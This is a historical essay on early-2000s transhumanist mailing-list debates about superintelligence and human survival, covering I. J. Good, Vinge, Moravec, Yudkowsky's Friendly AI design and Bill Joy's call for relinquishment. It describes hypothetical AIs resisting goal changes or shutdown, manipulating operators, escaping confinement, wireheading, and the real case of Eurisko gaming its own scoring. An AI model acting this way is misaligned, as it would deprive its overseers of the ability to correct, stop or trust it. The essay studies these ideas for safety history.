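# The early 2000s debate among transhumanists and Singularity advocates over AI and human survival

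## Before 2000: the mailing lists and the ideas they inherited

Around 2000, a small online community of transhumanists argued on mailing lists about whether humanity would survive the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence, and many transhumanists looked forward to more intelligent machines. Some came to believe that the outcome would depend on the design of the first one. They thought work on the design had to begin at once, although nobody knew when the machine would come or how likely disaster was. Others wanted to hurry, wanted to stop, or thought the work premature. The papers that came out of the argument between 2001 and 2008 are among the founding texts of what researchers now call AI safety.

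By 1970, two decades before the first of the mailing lists opened, I. J. Good had published both a warning about the danger of AI and a call to think about it early. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War.

### The Extropians and SL4

The Extropians were a transhumanist movement centred on the Extropy Institute in California, whose president was the philosopher Max More. "Extropy" was their word for a measure of intelligence, information, vitality, opportunity and capacity for growth. The institute ran a series of conferences from 1994, listed in its *Conferences & Summits*, and published a magazine on varied subjects. According to Neural's *Extropy n.2*, one 1993 issue included the roboticist Hans Moravec's "Pigs in cyberspace", the programmer Hal Finney on electronic cash, More on self-transformation, and a piece on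 nanometre-scale computers.

Their mailing list opened in 1991. In October 1996 its manager, David McFadzean, reposted the list's welcome message in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*. It described members as sharing "an interest in overcoming human limits through science, technology, and reason". They hoped for much longer lives, through cryonic suspension (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) if necessary, and for increased intelligence, nanotechnology and the colonisation of space. Many called themselves libertarians and wanted voluntary arrangements in place of government. The message included artificial intelligence among the members' hopes, with no warning about it. One of the movement's five principles was "Dynamic Optimism".

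By the end of the decade some subscribers wanted a narrower forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a nineteen-year-old self-taught writer on AI, announced one in April 1999. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) reported three standing complaints about the Extropians list: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. The new list was for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity quickly, and he vetted applicants. Its rules excluded the question "whether a future is desirable in principle" and nearly all ethics, and directed anyone who wanted to discuss these topics back to the Extropians list.

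SL4, the list where much of the later debate took place, followed at about the time that Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. The initials stand for "shock level 4", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised for attitudes to future technology. He explained on the Extropians list that year that a person's level marked what they could think about without being shocked. For someone at level 2 this included exploring the galaxy, and for someone at level 4 it included the Singularity. SL4's subscribers were therefore supposed to be past their shock and ready to discuss particulars.

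### The vocabulary

The word "Singularity" had two meanings by the time it reached the lists. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in the 1950s in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technical progress and of an approaching "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted the remark in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He wrote that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered the creation of superhuman intellect essential. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches. On the lists the word usually meant what Vinge meant by it, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible for humans to foresee. The Extropians debated this meaning for two weeks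 in September 1998, with Vinge taking part. The selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) open with Finney asking whether humans could understand their successors at all.

"Intelligence explosion" is Good's phrase for a chain reaction in which machines design better machines, which in turn design still better ones. The result is a "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who joined the Extropians list in 1995, defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) notes that this wording is deliberately neutral about how a superintelligence is built. It could be a program, a network of people and computers, or an enhanced brain.

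Yudkowsky's more specific term "seed AI" meant a program that starts below human level but understands its own design and can rewrite it. He set the idea out at length in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he began drafting after the 1998 discussions. A "hard takeoff" meant that a seed AI climbed from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability too fast for people to correct its mistakes. An "upload", a human mind copied from the brain into a computer, was another route to a fast mind. The economist Robin Hanson had been writing about the economics of uploads since 1994, and the idea also mattered personally to people who hoped to outlive their bodies.

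### Good's argument, 1959 to 1970

The fear that machines will replace their makers is much older than computers. In 1863, Samuel Butler wanted every machine destroyed before machines became the superior race, as Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) recounts. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good added a mechanism by which this could happen, and then a view of what to do about it.

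He gave the first version in a lecture at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, in December 1958, which IBM printed the following June. Most of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) concerns Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and how closely designers should copy the brain. Two paragraphs near the end discuss human survival. Good predicted that once engineers had an adequate machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could set it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then occur, the machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled it. He wrote that "the important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings," but did not say how to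 do so.

In the second paragraph, Good suspected that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it came close to a critical size. If so, there would be only a very short interval between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. This is essentially a hard takeoff, though Good didn't use the term. He wanted more work on simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, not a slowdown, because partial successes there would stretch out the transition and give people time to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if anyone managed to build one within a hundred years, would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a date between about 1972 and 1989. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the hundred years.

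Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the paper transhumanists knew best, opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." By this he meant a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

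Good was answering people who saw no point in building a machine with human intelligence. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody need build one, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good accepted the economic point but replied that if a machine of ordinary ability were possible, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. He gave less support for his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The argument requires each improvement to leave the next one achievable, and he did not consider that improvements might get harder to find faster than the machines got better at finding them.

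He estimated that the machine would be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value another author had put at £100,000 million. He called this amount a "megakeynes" but added that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a Keynes to build it. That is a billionth of the machine's estimated value, so on his figures even a minute chance of success would have justified the spending, provided the value was positive. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

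That forecast failed, as did the one of 1959. His 1970 argument is stronger because it does not depend on a forecast. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that even if there was only a small chance of having one soon, the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". (Muehlhauser inserted "soon" when quoting the passage, so Good's own phrase for the date is missing.) Good hoped for a thorough discussion of the implications and the safeguards by 1980. On this reasoning, a small probability of a very large consequence is enough to make the matter worth thinking about. The argument does not show that thinking about it so far in advance would achieve anything, but Good asked only for discussion, which takes little effort.

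In the same paper, Good answered the most natural objection, that people could always switch the machine off. He wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators and recommend paying them well. It could choose older men with no fear of losing their jobs and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned. The process could begin without force, through advice that people have reason to take. He concluded that we must watch the "motivation" of the machines, as we should with politicians.

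By 1970 Good had described an intelligence explosion, the short transition, the weakness of the off switch, the need to give the machine the right aim, and a reason to start early. Very few people took up these ideas. No association of the kind he wanted existed until the Extropy Institute or, on a stricter reading, the Singularity Institute. Good seems to have grown more pessimistic. According to a Roanoke College course page that draws on James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, he later thought "extinction" should replace "survival" in the first sentence of his 1965 paper.

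### Moravec and Vinge

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) was on the reading list that every new Extropian received. Moravec wrote that machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition with them, and that such machines "threaten our existence". He nevertheless thought that we have very little choice but to build them. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he argued that sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will strike, or the sun will expand, and that a bigger, more diverse and more competent culture copes better with such disasters. Because larger disasters are rarer, he concluded, a culture that grows fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

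Sound arithmetic supports the last claim. Suppose that a culture that does not grow runs a 1 per cent risk of destruction every century. Its chance of lasting n centuries is 0.99 to the power n, which falls towards zero. If growth instead halves the risk each century, to 0.5 per cent, then 0.25, and so on, the risks add up to only 2 per cent over all time, and the culture has about a 98 per cent chance of never being destroyed.

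This does not necessarily justify hurrying towards intelligent machines. The sun will not expand for billions of years, and large asteroids strike rarely, so a culture could spend centuries making the machines safe and lose very little. The argument also depends on what "our culture" means. Moravec thought of the machines as humanity's children, so in his sense the culture survives if they carry it on without us. The argument is much weaker for a reader who wants human beings to survive. The transhumanists inherited both the argument and this ambiguity.

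Vinge's 1993 essay was the most direct influence on the lists. Burden et al. credit it with popularizing the idea of a singularity, and note that he named the "physical extinction of the human race" as a possible result if nobody could prevent or confine the event. Vinge did not think confinement would work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to the outside world and with masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. Good had described a machine that used staff appointments to talk its way out of being switched off, and Vinge gave a general reason to expect a machine to escape human control. Both arguments imply that safety depends on giving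 the machine the right aims.

It is hard to say how representative these authors were. A commenter on Muehlhauser's timeline called it cherry-picked, since it omits the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked for criticism of the intelligence explosion from before 1993, and nobody in the thread produced any, though people seldom write about ideas they think aren't worth discussing. The timeline is good evidence that the ideas were in print early, but it is weak evidence that many people believed them.

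### What survives of the lists

The messages from the first five years of the Extropians list are gone. When a subscriber asked for an archive in August 1996, More (1996) replied in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* that none existed for those years and that a public one had begun a couple of weeks before. Tim Freeman (1996) explained in *History/archive of list* that the old list had been private and members needed a poster's permission to pass on a message, so anything of value there was "essentially lost". (Muehlhauser dates the first public posts to 1998, but he conceded that he probably had the year wrong after a reader pointed to posts from 1996 and 1997.) According to a comment under *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, there is also a later gap of about a year and a half between the end of the old archive and the start of the successor list's archive.

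An idea that first appears in the archive in 1996 may thus be several years older. From that summer on, though, the posts are better evidence than memoirs, because each carries a name and a date and could not be revised later. They show who held which view when, and who changed his mind. The subject was already well developed by then. *A double feature on the Extropians* recounts a 2023 reading of the archive that left its writer "constantly surprised" by how much of the modern discussion of AI risk was there in 1996.

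The archive records only the opinions of those who posted. For the 1998 debate on Vinge, Hanson invited comments from 34 people and received them from 13. The fifteen posts selected from the list discussion that followed came from eight writers. No survey of members' views on AI and survival has been found, although the list had a subject tag for polls. The nearest thing is a set of 1995 predictions by Eric Drexler, Nick Szabo and five other Extropians about when various technologies would arrive.

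The list's rules make silence especially hard to interpret. Subscribers were to refrain from "me-too" messages, so agreement left little trace. The list also explicitly excluded debate about the basics, and the welcome message warned that anyone who argued for a natural death at sixty could expect to be refuted and eventually ignored.

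## 1996 to 2001: from hurrying the Singularity to designing a Friendly AI

Yudkowsky at first held that superintelligence should arrive as soon as possible. He set out this view as a teenager in *Staring into the Singularity*, a 1996 web essay that begins with arithmetic about computers. In its example, human researchers double computing speed every two years, and then machines of human ability take over the research. The machines need two years for the next doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the doubling after that takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The intervals (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, after which the arithmetic sets no limit on speed. The sum is correct, but the argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought as the one before, an assumption that Good had left undefended.

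Yudkowsky concluded that people had one responsibility, to produce something smarter than themselves, and that any later problems, including morality, were for the smarter mind to solve. He reasoned that if some things really are right and others wrong, a superintelligence will find out which and act accordingly, and that if nothing is right or wrong, nobody has anything to lose. On this view, designing the machine's motives wasted time while people died of diseases it could have cured.

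The argument assumes that intelligence is enough to discover what is right, and that any mind that discovers what is right will want to do it. The second assumption is much weaker. A person can understand exactly what a neighbour wants and not care, and it isn't obvious why a better understanding would change this.

Yudkowsky still largely held this view in 2000, when he and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute. The Institute was a small charity that hoped to build a seed AI itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length work that the Institute published in June 2001, he recalled that he had almost started an internet company instead. Since the age of five he had planned to get rich and then pay for the things he wanted done, but he thought that nineteen out of twenty start-ups fail and that the Institute gave him better odds.

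In a series of essays for the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, Yudkowsky explained how he had given up his first position. In 2000 he had begun to ask how one would give an AI a morality, as a precaution in case his own theory was wrong, and the more he worked on the question, the less he believed the theory. He described a slow retreat in which he admitted a growing chance that he was mistaken while finding new justifications for the same plan. He was writing seven or eight years later and using his younger self as a warning to others, but the 2001 text fits his account. In it he wrote that he had already met several surprises large enough to overturn whole philosophical systems of his. He now thought that somebody had to design an AI to look for the right morality, but he still hoped that a good enough AI would correct its programmers' moral errors, so that every competent team would end up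 with "not a Friendly AI, but the Friendly AI".

### Why human expectations mislead

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, once it is advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the machine feels anything like human friendship. He distinguished between getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, getting it to learn which decisions are correct, and getting it to want to learn this, and he spent most of his effort on the last. He argued that any AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would already be good at learning, so the special difficulty was to direct that ability at the right subject. He thought programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, so he looked for a design that could recover from them. He considered lists of prohibitions worse than useless without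 such a design.

Before describing the design, he tried to dispel common assumptions about minds. He asked the reader to imagine punching a young AI on the nose. A person who was punched would feel a rush of adrenaline and clench their fists without thinking. The AI might conclude only that it had better not stand there next time. To invent retaliation, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that the attacker wanted to harm this particular object, that hitting back changes how people behave later, and that the change would serve its own goals. In another example, a man who hates the AI that runs a city's traffic pulls out a gigabyte of its memory. The AI can see that it now has too little memory to model the traffic, but it has no particular reason to think that the man was attacking "it" rather than the memory or the traffic.

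Retaliation, resentment, selfishness and the wish to rebel are complicated mental mechanisms that evolved over a very long time because they helped individuals reproduce. They will not appear in a program unless somebody puts them there or recreates the conditions that produced them. Yudkowsky complained that people kept replying that retaliation is useful, so an AI would discover it and then build it in as an instinct, because instincts are efficient. He answered that instincts are efficient for humans, whose neurons fire about 200 times a second and who therefore cannot stop to reason during a fight. An AI running on a processor with two billion cycles a second can work out each time whether to hit back. An instinct might save it a millisecond but would also make it hit back when that did harm, so an AI that judged the instinct by its present goals would reject it.

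Another objection, with obvious appeal for the libertarians on the lists, was that a community of selfish AIs should outcompete a community of Friendly ones, just as capitalist societies are far more productive than communist ones. Yudkowsky replied that markets work well because they get creatures who are already selfish to cooperate. AIs with a common goal could trade and compete if that proved the best way to reach it, and they could also use arrangements that selfish agents could never sustain.

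All this removes the reason to expect either hatred or kindness from a machine. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction that appeared on Ray Kurzweil's website that May, warns against both mistakes. People who assume that AIs have human vices guard against the wrong malfunctions, while those who assume human virtues never build them in. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI traffic controller that starts running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. It does this because it has no concept of running over pedestrians as bad, not because it is fanatical.

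These claims were based on evolutionary theory and thought experiments, since nobody had an AI of this kind to examine. The claims are strongest for an AI whose goals programmers write down directly. Yudkowsky himself noticed one exception, which was that a fairly stupid AI could pick up the idea of punching back from human literature and might then apply it with no sense of context, by strangling the attacker or bursting into tears.

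### Supergoals and subgoals

If an AI has only the goals its designers give it, they have to specify how goals relate to one another. Yudkowsky used "supergoal" for whatever the AI values for its own sake and "subgoal" for whatever it values only as a means to something else. For example, getting into the car is a subgoal of driving to work, which is a subgoal of earning money.

A subgoal gets all its value from predictions about what it will lead to. In his numerical example, the AI rates the future at 23.75 if it does A and at 8.94 if it does not, so doing A is worth the difference, 14.81. If some event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, then E is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. When the AI learns that the future with A is worth only 19, the value of A falls to 10.06 and the value of E falls to 8.35. If E no longer led to A, the AI would have no reason to bring E about.

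In a Friendly AI, Friendliness would be the only supergoal. The AI would improve itself because a more capable Friendly AI can do more good, and it would keep itself running for the same reason. It would have no separate desire for power or survival that Friendliness had to overrule. He argued that it would be an error for programmers to make self-improvement a supergoal too, even to get the AI to concentrate on it, because they wanted self-improvement only for the sake of something else and the AI would not know that.

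The scheme depends on builders being able to choose a mind's structure and keep it tidy. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can point to where the supergoals are in a human being, and he called the human arrangement a "godawful mess". He offered arguments for preferring a clean design, but could not show that a working AI would have one.

### Goals as hypotheses

A tidy goal system can also lead an AI to resist changes to its goals. *What is Friendly AI?* describes an AI in a car factory whose supergoal is to paint cars green. When the factory switches to red cars, the AI predicts that if the programmers change its goal, its future self will paint cars red, which is a bad outcome by its present goal. It therefore resists the change, without any fear or pride. Yudkowsky also gave the example of an AI with three supergoals whose programmers want to delete one. The AI expects to fulfil three supergoals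 if it blocks the programmers and two if it doesn't, so it blocks them.

Yudkowsky's solution was to have the AI treat its supergoals as hypotheses. The AI would take "Friendliness" to refer to something outside itself, and would treat its present goals as its best estimate of that thing rather than as the definition. He called this "external reference semantics". An AI would already treat facts this way. *What is Friendly AI?* gives the example of a programmer who types that the sky is blue. A sufficiently advanced AI takes the typing as evidence of what the programmer believes, and the programmer's belief as evidence about the sky. When the programmer adds the next day that the sky is a different colour at night, the AI revises its belief, since that belief rested only on the programmer's word. The AI would treat statements about goals the same way.

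The car factory can show how much a correction can count, with proportions borrowed from an example in which Yudkowsky had an AI learn whether curiosity leads to discoveries. (He said he had pulled the numbers out of a hat.) Suppose the AI is 90 per cent sure that it should paint cars green, and gives red the other 10 per cent. If red is right, it expects the programmer to say "red" nine times in ten. If green is right, it expects the programmer to say "red" by mistake only once in ten thousand times.

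Of 100,000 possible worlds, red is right in 10,000, and the programmer says "red" in 9,000 of those. Green is right in the other 90,000, and the programmer says "red" in 9 of those. Once the AI hears "red", only 9,009 worlds remain possible, and red is right in 9,000 of them. The AI's belief in red has risen from 10 per cent to 9,000/9,009, or 99.9 per cent.

Almost all of this shift comes from the AI's confidence that programmers rarely make that mistake. If it expected them to say "red" wrongly one time in ten, 9,000 green worlds would remain alongside the 9,000 red ones, and its belief in red would rise only to 50 per cent. Yudkowsky concluded that programmers must never exaggerate. If one in five of the statements they call 99 per cent certain is false, the AI will learn to read "99 per cent" as "80 per cent". He also admitted what he called an unfortunate circularity, since the AI's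 belief that programmers are reliable comes from the programmers. The AI can partly check this belief against experience, but one that began by thinking their statements worthless might be impossible to reassure.

### Why the AI should accept correction

An AI that is unsure of its goals has a reason to let people change them. If the programmers know more about Friendliness than it does, blocking them would harm what it is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky extended this to the AI's own code. A line of code would be evidence that some programmer had once thought it a good idea. Writing a craving for ice cream into such an AI should have no more effect than typing a message telling it that it ought to crave ice cream.

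He did not think uncertainty was enough, and he showed why in four short comic scenes. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, and it proposes to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The first AI has a fixed goal, so it ignores his protests. The second has the higher goal of making him satisfied with its goals, so it offers to rewire his brain. The third understands that its goals are supposed to reflect what a sane programmer wants, and it agrees to change them, but it has already transformed the Midwest. The fourth has learned from past errors that it can be wrong. It reasons that a ten-second delay does little harm compared with accidentally destroying the Midwest, so it asks him first.

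The AI that offers to rewire the programmer's brain takes its goals from a signal, his approval, and it can produce that signal without doing what he wants. Yudkowsky warned that a carelessly built system with "probabilistic" goals would fail in the same way, because it would pursue whatever adjusted numbers that were probabilities in name only.

The later parts of the book add further layers to the design, according to a summary on the Alignment Forum website. The programmers would give the AI both their moral judgements and the reasons behind them, so that it could predict their answers and catch their mistakes. It would also regard its whole goal system as the work of fallible people, so it could correct a mistake in the basic design. According to the summary, an AI needs uncertain goals as soon as it can resist changes to them, and it needs the complete system once a hard takeoff is even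 remotely possible.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to defer to people only until it justifiably believed that it knew better. He thought a young AI should follow human decisions because the humans were more likely to be right, and because a mature AI could repair any human error that was not permanent. The plan depended on the AI being right when it concluded that it knew better, but an AI whose idea of Friendliness had gone wrong early on might be just as confident.

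### How a goal system could fail

The book calls one kind of failure a "subgoal stomp", in which the AI pursues a means so single-mindedly that it destroys the end. For example, an AI asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on the proof, killing everyone. Yudkowsky saw two ways this could happen. First, a Friendly AI might not look far enough ahead to notice the harm. He thought this unlikely, because an AI able to convert the solar system would be intelligent enough to see that people objected, and because smaller mistakes of the same kind would turn up in the laboratory first. Second, the programmers might have made the proof a supergoal. Intelligence would not prevent the harm in that case, because the AI would understand that people objected but have no reason to care.

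Wireheading is when an AI pursues its own measure of success instead of the success itself. The name comes from the idea of running a wire into the brain's pleasure centre. Some critics thought wireheading was inevitable. They argued that any mind needs a signal that it has reached a goal, and that it will come to care about the signal. Yudkowsky replied that an AI judges possible futures by its present goals. If it cares about people and foresees a future self that only increases a counter, it will avoid that future because nobody in it is helping people. This reply works for an AI whose goals already refer to the outside world, but it does not show how to give an AI such goals instead of goals about the counter. The critics could fairly have pressed him on this.

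Yudkowsky discussed one real case, Eurisko, a program built in about 1980 by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko invented rules of thumb and scored each one's value. One rule reached almost the highest possible score because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Another rule was that all the rules the machine had invented were terrible and should be deleted, and by luck it was among the first rules it deleted. To prevent rules from getting false credit, Lenat put part of the code where the program could not alter it. Yudkowsky agreed that this would work for an early AI but not for one that could rewrite itself completely. He proposed telling the AI that changes to its goal system are dangerous and having it avoid them until it could predict their results. Eurisko is good evidence that a program can corrupt its own standards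 without anyone intending it, but it was far too simple to test Yudkowsky's proposal.

For cases where the AI's own judgement was the likely source of error, he proposed "ethical injunctions", rules that the AI never breaks because it is more likely to break them by mistake than for a good reason. People who decide that the end justifies the means are usually wrong, so a sensible person distrusts that thought in himself. The main injunction for a young AI was never to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. If it ever concluded that it should, something had probably gone wrong with it.

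Yudkowsky saw a paradox in such a rule. A sufficiently wise AI should be able to tell when the rule no longer applies, but a young AI that thinks itself sufficiently wise has probably malfunctioned. He suggested that the AI could drop the rule once it was comfortably smarter than humans, reasoning that it would lack the human tendency to overrate itself. He conceded that an AI that had stopped being Friendly would probably ignore injunctions altogether. They were mainly useful earlier, while the AI was still Friendly and could help build safeguards against its own later versions. One such safeguard was a readable record of the AI's thoughts, stored where it could not alter them, so that any intention to deceive would be recorded before the deception began.

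### From design to survival

The conclusion that human survival depends on an AI's design requires more premises than the near-truism that an AI's goals depend on its design. A badly designed traffic controller could kill many people, but the survivors would switch it off and build a better one. Yudkowsky supplied most of the missing premises in a table of assumptions that a designer should make.

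The AI must have great power. He assumed that it would control nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, and would not depend on the human economy. Power matters because even an AI that wanted to exterminate humanity would have reason to be polite to people while they were its equals, so its good behaviour then would be little evidence of how it would behave later. Its rise must also be fast. He assumed that it would go from takeoff to superintelligence in weeks or hours, and that people could not intervene along the way. Finally, there must be no second chance, so that one unrecoverable error in the first version would be enough to cause disaster. Advocates of this view did not trust confinement to make up for a bad design.

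Yudkowsky's argument also relied on what he called convergent subgoals, which are means that serve almost any end. They include staying in existence, becoming more capable, protecting one's present goals and turning all available matter into computers. An AI that pursued these subgoals and gave no weight to human life would destroy people as a side effect. Without such subgoals, a powerful AI with the wrong goals might do something merely odd, such as building a 200-foot cheesecake, one of Yudkowsky's own examples. He noted that the argument presumes goals that an AI can always fulfil a little better with more resources. An AI whose only goal was to bake one cheesecake would have no reason to do anything afterwards.

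Yudkowsky called his assumptions "conservative" in the engineer's sense. A cautious banker financing a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks. The engineer's assumption tells a builder what to prepare for, but it is not evidence of what will happen. Yudkowsky also believed that an extremely rapid rise was the most likely outcome, and he referred readers to his paper on seed AI for support. His argument from the stakes did not depend on that paper's account of self-improvement. He calculated that a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI that affected everyone deserved as much weight as the certainty of one that controlled a big city's traffic, because 0.1 per cent of the six billion people then alive was six million, about the number of drivers and pedestrians in such a city. Good had made the same kind of argument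 in 1970.

The premises also affect which designs matter. If a single AI gets far ahead of the others, its design decides the outcome. Yudkowsky's table also allowed for a world of many AIs, in which one unfriendly AI among millions could do severe damage. In that world, a good design for the first AI is not enough unless that AI can also restrain the rest. If nobody can produce a Friendly design, survival depends on whether anyone builds the machine at all, which was the subject of the arguments about delay.

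*What is Friendly AI?* uses the same idea of caution to argue for starting at once, under the heading "Today, Not tomorrow". It argues that a cautious forecaster would predict AI in thirty years, but someone responsible for safety should prepare to need Friendliness in five. The article compares the problem to the Y2K bug. Giving a program four-digit years takes almost no work at the start and a great deal once everything depends on two digits, and uncertain goals might likewise be easy to include early and hard to add later. The comparison holds only if people can tell in advance which features they will need. The article gives some reason to doubt this, since the Institute knew of only one project advanced enough even to begin.

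The article also claims that making an AI Friendly would take little effort compared with making an AI, and that faster computers would make AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier. The point about computers supports starting work on Friendliness early, whether or not the estimate of effort is right. The estimate had little evidence behind it, because nobody had done either job. The Institute believed it could create true AI within ten years, a belief the article admits was not cautious, and no such AI existed when the ten years ended in 2011.

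### First reactions

The idea had critics before the book was finished. In January 2001 Eugen Leitl, a frequent poster on the Extropians list, claimed that any AI capable enough to be useful would be uncontrollable. The reply was that uncontrollable does not mean unfriendly. This is logically correct, since most people cannot control their friends but are safe with them anyway. But it left Leitl's claim unchallenged, which made the design of the AI's motives the only protection. Yudkowsky took the same position in the book, where he wrote, "You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI."

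Ben Goertzel, the chief technology officer of Webmind, a company trying to build a general AI, disagreed with Yudkowsky about how fast AI would develop. He expected it to grow slowly within a human economy, giving people time to deal with problems as they appeared. Yudkowsky's table lists almost exactly this expectation among the things a designer should not rely on. Goertzel nevertheless called the book the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler also praised it. Both endorsements appear at the front of the book itself, so they are poor evidence of its general reception. Goertzel's does show that a reader could admire the analysis of goals without accepting the hard takeoff that made it urgent.

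In April 2001, Wired News brought the subject to readers outside the mailing lists with a story on a draft of the book, headlined "Making HAL Your Pal". HAL is the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Yudkowsky was trying to discourage his readers from making exactly this sort of comparison.

Yudkowsky soon came to regard the book as out of date, and by 2004 he had replaced its account of what an AI should want with a proposal called Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The idea of uncertain goals has lasted longer. In 2016 Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley formalized it as the "off-switch game", in which a robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off. Yudkowsky objected that the reason disappears once the robot has learned all it can from the person and still disagrees. In a 2025 paper at the AAAI conference, Russell and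 others considered robots that know things the person does not. They found that such a robot may sometimes do best to avoid being switched off, even when it wants exactly what the person wants and the person is perfectly rational.

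## 2000 to 2002: whether to stop, delay or go ahead

In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", the cover story of the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, Bill Joy argued that people should agree not to build dangerous AI. Joy was a founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Such an agreement would make designing a Friendly AI much less urgent. The transhumanists who answered him rejected a permanent ban, but some of them spent the next two years arguing about whether to delay AI or hurry to build a safe one first.

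### Joy's essay and the Stanford panel

In October 1999 Joy gave a short talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, which he later expanded into the essay. He compared twentieth-century weapons with the technologies he expected to follow. Nuclear weapons had required large plants, for example to process uranium, or expertise that few people had. The new technologies would be small and portable, so small groups could use them and governments would find them much harder to control. He thought people might well create AIs more intelligent than themselves within a century. He asked for a discussion of what humanity wanted to become, but did not yet propose giving anything up.

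The essay concerned genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which Joy thought more dangerous than bombs because their products could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a machine that copied itself every hour would become more than sixteen million machines in a day, if the materials lasted. Viruses already copy themselves, and Joy expected that nanomachines and intelligent robots could do so too. Knowledge alone might be enough to make such things, so he feared both accidents and the few people who would want to cause a catastrophe. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

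The argument is strongest for engineered viruses, which need no intelligence to spread, and weaker for AI. In Yudkowsky's view, an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone without copying itself, and a Friendly one could copy itself and do no harm. Joy thought the knowledge was dangerous whoever had it, so he had little reason to distinguish a careful AI project from a careless one.

In April, Joy defended his views at a Stanford University panel, chaired by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. An Extropian in the audience understood Joy to put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 per cent. Joy spoke mostly about lethal germs that a disturbed person could make in a basement. He said little about how relinquishment would work, beyond pointing to arms-control treaties with inspections and, once, to strict legal liability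 for companies.

Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, replied with a safeguard called the "broadcast architecture". Nanomachines would receive their instructions from a central transmitter instead of carrying a full set, so they could not get out of control on their own. The Extropian in the audience was generally on Merkle's side but argued that such machines could also receive bad instructions, and that it would be simpler to build machines that do one job a set number of times and then stop working.

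The panel also disagreed about how soon intelligent machines would come. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec expected rapid progress because computers were getting faster so quickly. John Holland, a pioneer of computer programs that imitate evolution, compared AI to fusion power, on which billions of dollars had been spent over five decades without a good enough theory. John Koza, another expert on such programs, said that evolving a program to match roughly one second of brain activity had taken him about 10¹⁵ operations, or months on an ordinary computer. Kurzweil replied that anyone can copy a program once it has evolved, so the computation has to be done only once. A year later the Extropians debated almost the same points in an argument about human survival.

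### The transhumanist replies

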